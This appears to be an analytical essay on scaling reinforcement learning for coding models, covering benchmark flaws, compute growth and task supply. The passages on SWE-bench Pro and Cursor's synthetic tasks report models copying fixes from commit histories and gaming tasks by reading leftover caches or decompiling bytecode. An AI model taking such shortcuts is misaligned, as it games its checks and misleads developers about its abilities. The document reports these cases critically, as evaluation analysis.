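A gap in the range of task difficulty can produce a plateau well below 100%. If the sixth group were 64 times harder still, the score would rise from 82.3% at about 1 million GPU-hours to only 84.3% at 16 million, then jump 7 points with the next quadrupling of compute. A sigmoid fitted before that jump would probably put the ceiling near 83%, which the model would later pass.

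*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar explanation for the smooth curves of pre-training. It suggests that a network learns skills in discrete chunks, starting with those it needs most often, and that these many small jumps add up to a smooth power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a related effect when models make repeated attempts without further training. The average over many problems followed a power law although no single problem did, and the average lost that shape when there were too few very hard problems. Neither study tested RL on code, so the five-group model is only an analogy for it.

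### Do models learn coding problems in groups?

Models seem to learn to solve some coding problems quite suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language. Before training, the model solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Training first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, the model fully solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its pass rate jumped to nearly 100%. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have wrongly concluded that training had failed.

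On a harder family of puzzles, the same partial credit never produced a full solution. A group of problems stuck at zero might therefore need more compute, or it might be out of reach for this model and recipe, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately, because an average over a mixed set hides their results.

Models learn ordinary contest problems at different speeds, but without such sharp jumps. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained only on easy problems improved early, while one trained only on hard problems improved much more slowly. *DRIVE* (2025) grouped 175 LeetCode problems by the model's initial success rate. The middle group improved fastest, the easiest had little room to improve, and the hardest barely improved. The straight line in the example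 requires problems evenly spread in difficulty, which nobody has shown to be true of real coding benchmarks.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown. OpenAI took the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

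- 49 had tests that insisted on details of the original fix
- 26 had tests for features that the description didn't mention
- 7 had other faults

In one of the 49, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that doesn't define the function fails immediately.

The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 found difficult. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. At most 83.6% of the benchmark is therefore sound, and the best score was just below that. If the leading model failed all 82, only about 14 of its roughly 96 failures were on sound problems, so even a large improvement in the model would have looked like a plateau.

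But models do pass flawed problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its staff had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of original fixes or problem descriptions, so those models had evidently seen some of the benchmark in training.

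Scores have since risen far above the share of sound tasks. A table from R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5%. A model with that score fails about 22 problems, so it must pass at least 59 of the 82 flawed ones. The share of sound tasks therefore doesn't limit scores, but scores above it are doubtful evidence of better programming.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher reviewed the findings, 200 were classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks put the number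 at 249, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes an audit that found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. The two counts of broken tasks leave only 482 to 531 sound ones. Even a model that passed every sound task would also have to pass 56 to 105 broken ones to reach that score.

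Lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes, explain some of those passes. The agents listed this as the main fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of these too, it would still need 26 to 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. A model can pass such a task by guessing the unstated detail or by having seen the fix.

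A model can also look up the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026) reports a test by Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor hid those histories and restricted internet access. R&D World lists Anthropic's figure for the same model, 69.2%. That is 18 points below 87.1% with no difference in training, although differences in agent software or settings may explain part of the gap.

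The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% also doesn't measure the return to RL compute, because it tracks the best score at each date across different models, and developers mostly don't publish how much RL compute they used. The gain would be about 14 points per doubling if RL compute had doubled four times in those eight months, or about 7 if it had doubled eight times. Both figures would include the effects of everything else that changed, including inference compute. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic's system card gives scores at maximum thinking effort and takes rivals' scores from their own publications, so even models in the same table may have run under different conditions.

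### Checking whether a benchmark still has room

A flat score is more likely to reflect the benchmark than the training if several quite different models all stop near it. If another model scores well above the plateau on the same tasks, the benchmark still leaves room for improvement. The research runs on SWE-bench Verified described earlier ended between about 33% and 63%. Flawed tests may have lowered those scores, but at least 20% of the benchmark's tasks were apparently sound and still unsolved, so higher scores were possible.

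Developers can also look at which tasks the model still fails. If most of these tasks have faulty tests, more training can't raise the score much except by teaching the model to match those tests. If many are sound, moderately difficult tasks that the model sometimes solves, the recipe or the training data is a more likely cause of the flat score.

Even on sound tasks, a pass rate doesn't reflect improvements that the tests don't measure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps with two different rewards. One rewarded correct programs, and the other rewarded programs that were also fast compared with human solutions. The pass rates were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.2%. But the share of programs that were correct and fast enough to rank in the top 30% of human solutions was 9.3% with the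 first reward and 19.1% with the second. The experiment compares two rewards rather than two amounts of compute, but it shows that models with similar pass rates can differ a lot in how fast their code runs.

### Ratings and odds

A Codeforces rating, unlike a pass rate, has no fixed maximum. On an Elo-type scale, a rise of about 120 points doubles the odds of finishing ahead of a given opponent. Suppose a model starts level with that opponent and gains 120 points from each doubling of RL compute. Over five doublings, its chance of finishing ahead goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The rating rises by the same amount each time, while the gain in that chance shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3.

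Researchers can apply the same idea to a pass rate by using the ratio of failures to successes, F. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that F followed a power law in CoinRun, a simple video game. With the best model size for each amount of compute, C, F fell roughly as C^−0.40 in easy mode and C^−0.48 in hard mode, so each doubling of compute reduced F by 24% to 28%.

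The pass rate is 1/(1 + F). If F = (C_mid/C)^B, the pass rate follows the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues used, with the starting score set to zero and the ceiling set to 100%. A plot of log F against log C is then a straight line. With a lower ceiling, the plot levels off. At the published coding ceiling of 61.5%, F would stop falling at about 0.63.

This test is unreliable when a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. In the five-group example, returns seem to fall over the last three quadruplings before the score passes 98%, which add 20, 19 and 10 points. But the same quadruplings multiply the odds of success by 2.3, 3.4 and 10, which suggests rising returns.

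To show a real slowdown in coding, a developer would have to rate several checkpoints from one training run, with known compute and the same number of attempts per problem. The contests would have to be newer than the training data, and the opponents strong enough to sometimes beat the model, because if it finishes first in every contest, the results give only a minimum for its rating. The published rating of 2,724 for o3 can't show a slowdown, since it comes from one checkpoint and selection among 1,162 attempts.

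Ratings can still level off because the model itself has reached a limit. Hilton and colleagues found that ratings in the competitive game Dota 2 fitted a power law in compute except at high skill levels. They suspect that the models they trained had a maximum attainable rating, but had too little data at those levels to estimate it.

### Using compute as the measure of performance

Hilton and colleagues also proposed replacing the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least compute that any model size in the same family needs to reach that score. This measure works with any score, even one that rises unevenly during training. In the shooting game StarPilot, for instance, the score rises unevenly because an agent needs real skill to reach 5 or 10 points but not much more to reach 15 or 20.

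For coding, intrinsic performance might work like this. Suppose the best model size for each budget reaches a pass rate of 60% after 4,000 GPU-hours and 62% after 16,000. A model that scores 60% then has an intrinsic performance of 4,000, and one that scores 62% has 16,000. The 2-point gain counts as a fourfold improvement, so a shortage of benchmark tasks at the right difficulty no longer looks like a slowdown in training. If a small model takes 16,000 GPU-hours to reach 60%, its intrinsic performance is still only 4,000, a quarter of what a better-sized model could have achieved with the same compute.

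In the games and a simple digit-recognition task, intrinsic performance I followed

I^−β = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

where N is model size, E is the amount of experience in training, and the other symbols are fitted constants. For a fixed model, more experience shrinks the second term towards zero, and I levels off at a value set by model size. The formula can therefore show that a particular model is near its limit. The exponents were usually closer between the easy and hard modes of one game than between different games, which suggests that the difficulty setting affects the scores more than the underlying law.

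Intrinsic performance cannot reveal diminishing returns along the line of best results, because there it equals compute by definition. The line would stay straight even if RL became less productive for every model size at once. The measure also fails once several compute budgets all reach 100%, and Hilton and colleagues warn that it cannot extrapolate to scores that no model has yet reached.

Calculating it also takes many training runs. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of up to 512 for StarPilot, CoinRun and a third game, and repeated each run three times, but still considered their exponents uncertain. A coding version would need a family of language models with comparable pre-training, several RL runs at each size, and a decision about whether to count the pre-training compute. The Qwen2.5 experiments by Tan and colleagues come closest to this design, but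 the models were trained on mathematics.

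## How much further can reinforcement learning compute grow?

Even with a sound benchmark and a recipe far below its ceiling, progress can slow because RL compute grows more slowly. On a log-linear curve, each doubling of RL compute adds the same gain, so progress slows when doublings take longer. RL compute could grow very quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it started as a small share of developers' training spending. Once RL takes up much of the training budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

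### RL's share of training compute

Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training that model, so the percentage is right. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours for all of V3's own post-training, about a twentieth of what R1-Zero's RL took.

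The 3.75% is a share of chip time. The share of operations is probably lower, because RL consists mostly of generating text, which uses less of a chip's peak speed. In a comparison of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumes that developers reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in RL. At those RL rates, R1-Zero's run would have used 0.6% to 2.4% as many operations as V3's pre-training, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴.

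Other developers' models range from almost nothing to more than 100%:

| Model | RL compute relative to pre-training | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues, from DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
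| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | more than 100%, for all post-training | Cursor |

Even a large RL run can be a low share of compute if pre-training was much larger. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's RL stage took 140,000 GPU-hours, more than R1-Zero's, but Nvidia started from a Llama model with about 13 times the pre-training compute of V3, R1-Zero's base model. Nvidia and Microsoft had also fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models, which probably reduced the RL they needed.

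*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives DeepSeek's later figure of 10% once as the budget for RL and once as the budget for all post-training, without stating GPU-hours either time. If DeepSeek is comparing with V3's original pre-training, 10% would be about 266,000 GPU-hours, or 2.7 times R1-Zero's total. It's unclear whether the budget covers the RL that DeepSeek used to train specialist models in six domains, including programming and agentic coding, before combining their skills in one model. DeepSeek reports that performance improved consistently as the RL budget grew, and it expects more compute to help further.

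The introduction and post-training chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) do not update the percentage. The share would also be harder to define for this model because DeepSeek has replaced the final RL stage with *on-policy distillation*, though it still trains specialists with RL. In on-policy distillation, the combined model makes its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. Like RL, this stage uses compute for sampling, but its training signal comes from other models instead of tests.

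Pre-training has grown as well. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives about three times as many operations, so RL compute would have to triple to keep the same share.

Some developers publish only how much their RL compute has grown. OpenAI claims it used an order of magnitude more training compute for o3 than for o1, which came out four months earlier. Khatri and colleagues, citing xAI, report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Cursor scaled RL twentyfold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, released a few months apart. If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training compute was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least 5% as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

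SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more RL compute drove 18 months of gains. The claim comes from outside OpenAI. If it is right, RL had little competition from pre-training for OpenAI's training budget in that period. SemiAnalysis also says OpenAI has since fixed its pre-training problems, which would bring that competition back.

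### Epoch AI's forecast

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the fast growth of RL compute would end soon. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by 10 every few months, as happened between o1 and o3, it would reach the limit set by total training compute, perhaps within a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The forecast depends on how far RL compute was below the limit, the total compute of the largest training runs. Epoch AI used an estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations for DeepSeek-R1's RL and put the largest training runs above 10²⁶, a gap of about 170-fold. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and the limit rose fourfold a year, RL compute would reach the limit in about 11 months.

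The estimate for R1 was almost certainly too high. DeepSeek reports about 142,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, those hours allow only 5.1 × 10²³ operations. Reaching 6 × 10²³ with faster 8-bit arithmetic would require about 59% of peak speed, far above the 5% to 20% that Epoch AI assumes for RL. At those rates and 16-bit precision, the two runs used between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ operations, and closing the gap would take four to seven months longer.

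The leading developers may have started from a higher level of RL compute than R1's. If o3 used ten times as much as R1, the forecast date moves another five months earlier. Because RL compute is growing so fast, even a large error in the starting point shifts the date by only a few months.

Cursor's post-training compute had passed its base model's pre-training compute by February 2026, within the year that Epoch AI had suggested. Ord had read xAI's Grok 4 chart as a sign that RL compute had already matched pre-training compute at xAI by July 2025. However, RL compute can match one model's pre-training compute without total training compute reaching the industry's limit. Cursor doesn't identify the base model, which may have used much less pre-training compute than the largest models.

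DeepSeek scaled RL more slowly. Between January and December 2025, its reported RL compute rose from 3.75% to more than 10% of pre-training compute, a factor of at least 2.7 in 11 months. Tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it by about 560, to 21 times pre-training compute. DeepSeek is unlikely to have described that as "exceeds 10%", so its RL compute probably grew closer to fourfold a year, even though RL was still far from using up the company's compute budget.

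These figures support Epoch AI's reasoning that the fast phase had to be short, but they don't show when it ended at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A proper test would need the RL compute of several successive models from one of those companies.

### Gains per year

If RL compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it needs to grow by a factor F is

years = log F / log g

If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 4 = 1.7 years, and a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years. On a log-linear curve that gains b points per doubling of compute, the score rises by b × log₂ g points a year when compute grows g-fold a year. The table uses the invented curve introduced at the start, which gains 5 points per doubling.

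| Growth in RL compute | Time for 10× | Time for 10,000× | Doublings per year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× every four months | 4 months | 1.3 years | 10 | 50 |
| 10× a year | 1 year | 4 years | 3.3 | 17 |
| 4× a year | 1.7 years | 6.6 years | 2 | 10 |
| 2× a year | 3.3 years | 13.3 years | 1 | 5 |

When compute growth slows from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, the yearly gain falls from 50 points to 10, although each doubling still adds 5. (A pass rate couldn't rise by 50 points a year for long.) Scores plotted by release date would bend sharply, even though they would still form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Anyone who looks only at release dates could easily conclude that the training recipe is near its ceiling when compute is just growing more slowly.

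Slow growth in compute can lead to the opposite mistake, because it can spread the last few points below a ceiling over several releases and make the approach look like modest but steady progress. Late in a run on the coding curve fitted by Khatri and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining distance to the ceiling to about 8% of what it was. A model 10 points below its ceiling would come within a point of it after four months of the fast growth, but only after 20 months if compute grew fourfold a year.

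Better recipes can make up for some of the lost growth, and how much depends on what they improve:

- A recipe that needs half as much compute for any given score is worth one extra doubling. That adds 5 points once, or six months of progress at fourfold a year.
- If efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate Ord has allowed for, effective compute grows by 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. The score then rises by 18 points a year, and a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 3.7 years.
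- A recipe that gains 10 points per doubling instead of 5 raises the yearly gain from 10 points to 20 for as long as the curve stays straight.

Ord expects progress to slow from 2027, partly because he thinks RL is approaching its limits. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fast.

### Chips and the competition from pre-training

Existing data centers could supply far more compute than the published runs used. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It puts the capacity of their data center, Colossus 2, at a million H100-equivalents. If an H800 counts as one H100, a cluster that size could supply R1-Zero's GPU-hours in about six minutes and 10,000 times as many in six weeks.

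So one partnership already has enough hardware for a 10,000-fold increase over R1-Zero, but not for a similar increase over the largest current runs. A developer whose RL already uses a tenth of such a cluster for six weeks can increase its RL compute 10-fold by using the whole cluster for the same time. Any further increase would require more hardware or a longer run.

Developers are also unlikely to give RL the whole cluster. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that Cursor got better RL results from models with a lower pre-training loss, which is a reason to keep spending on pre-training. In Jingyan Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share for RL was at most 32% of the combined budget. If the same were true of coding, a developer that used 10% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, as DeepSeek did, would already be giving RL 9% of the total and could raise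 RL compute only about 3.5-fold before it had to enlarge the whole budget.

Experiments also use compute. Epoch AI warned that developers may need many parallel runs to find out which problems and rewards work, and that these could use far more compute than the main run. The study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, at most a quarter of them on its largest run.

### Waiting for tests

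More chips let a developer run more attempts at once, but they don't make a slow test suite finish sooner. R1-Zero completed 10,400 steps in 198 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Song and colleagues' software agent may spend up to 90 minutes on a single attempt. If every step had to wait for a 90-minute attempt, 10,400 steps would take 650 days, however many GPUs the developer had.

Developers avoid most of this waiting by letting attempts overlap with updates. In the recipe of Khatri and colleagues, the GPUs that update the model can run up to eight steps ahead of those that generate attempts. With that much overlap, a 90-minute attempt would limit training to about one step every 11 minutes, so 10,400 steps would take 81 days. A developer could then use extra compute for larger batches, which raised the ceiling somewhat in mathematics, but not to run many more steps in the same time.

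Every attempt also needs its own sandbox, such as a container. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that one cluster of its sandbox system manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. If a cluster had 200,000 sandboxes and every attempt took 90 minutes, it could complete about 133,000 attempts an hour. The 15 million attempts of the largest mathematics run would then take about five days, and a hundred times as many would take 1.3 years. The number of sandboxes and the CPUs that run them would therefore have to grow along with the number of GPUs.

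Long attempts are also more likely to be interrupted. In DeepSeek's cluster, more urgent jobs can displace a running one at any time, and hardware fails regularly. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would bias the model toward shorter answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek therefore records every token as the model generates it, along with every command in the sandbox, so that an attempt can continue where it stopped.

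### Running out of tasks

More RL compute has to go into more tasks, more attempts at each task or longer attempts. For the code agent in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues with their fixes and ended up with 24,667 tasks. An AI agent built a working copy of each project, and DeepSeek counted the build as successful only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. At 16 attempts per task, one pass through the set takes about 395,000 attempts, so 15 million attempts would go through it about 38 times. In Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, repeating the data 25 times did no measurable harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting.

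Larger collections exist. Chen and colleagues built one from GitHub with 807,693 tasks, about 33 times as many. If all of those tasks were usable, the number of attempts could grow fourfold a year for two and a half years before tasks were repeated more often than they are today.

Many coding tasks stop being useful during RL because the model learns to solve them every time. Cursor reports that Composer solves most of its training problems after enough RL, so Cursor selects and creates harder ones throughout the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one method of creating them, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model has to rewrite the feature so that the project's original tests pass.

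This method can supply a large number of tasks, but the model may find ways to pass them without writing the required code. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. If such shortcuts go unnoticed, extra compute trains the model to find leftovers instead of writing features, even as the training reward rises.

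Over the next few years, the number of usable tasks will probably limit coding more than the number of chips, though the evidence comes from companies that got around the task limit. Cursor's 25-fold increase took about two months, from March to May 2026, which is much faster than total training compute grows.

### Decisions to stop

A developer that has the chips and the tasks can also choose not to use them, for instance by pausing training over safety concerns. Training on agentic software tasks consists almost entirely of tool use, so a developer that stopped its models from using tools would halt this training.

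A pause's effect on a coding curve depends on how long it lasts. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 5% in two weeks and doubles in six months. On the invented curve, a two-week pause delays a gain of about 0.4 points, and a six-month pause delays a gain of 5 points.

The pause only delays those points if the developer keeps adding chips in the meantime, since the next run can then be as large as it would have been without the pause. The loss lasts longer if the developer permanently restricts some kinds of training, such as by removing internet access or monitoring every attempt more closely. Each attempt then costs more, and the same budget pays for fewer of them.
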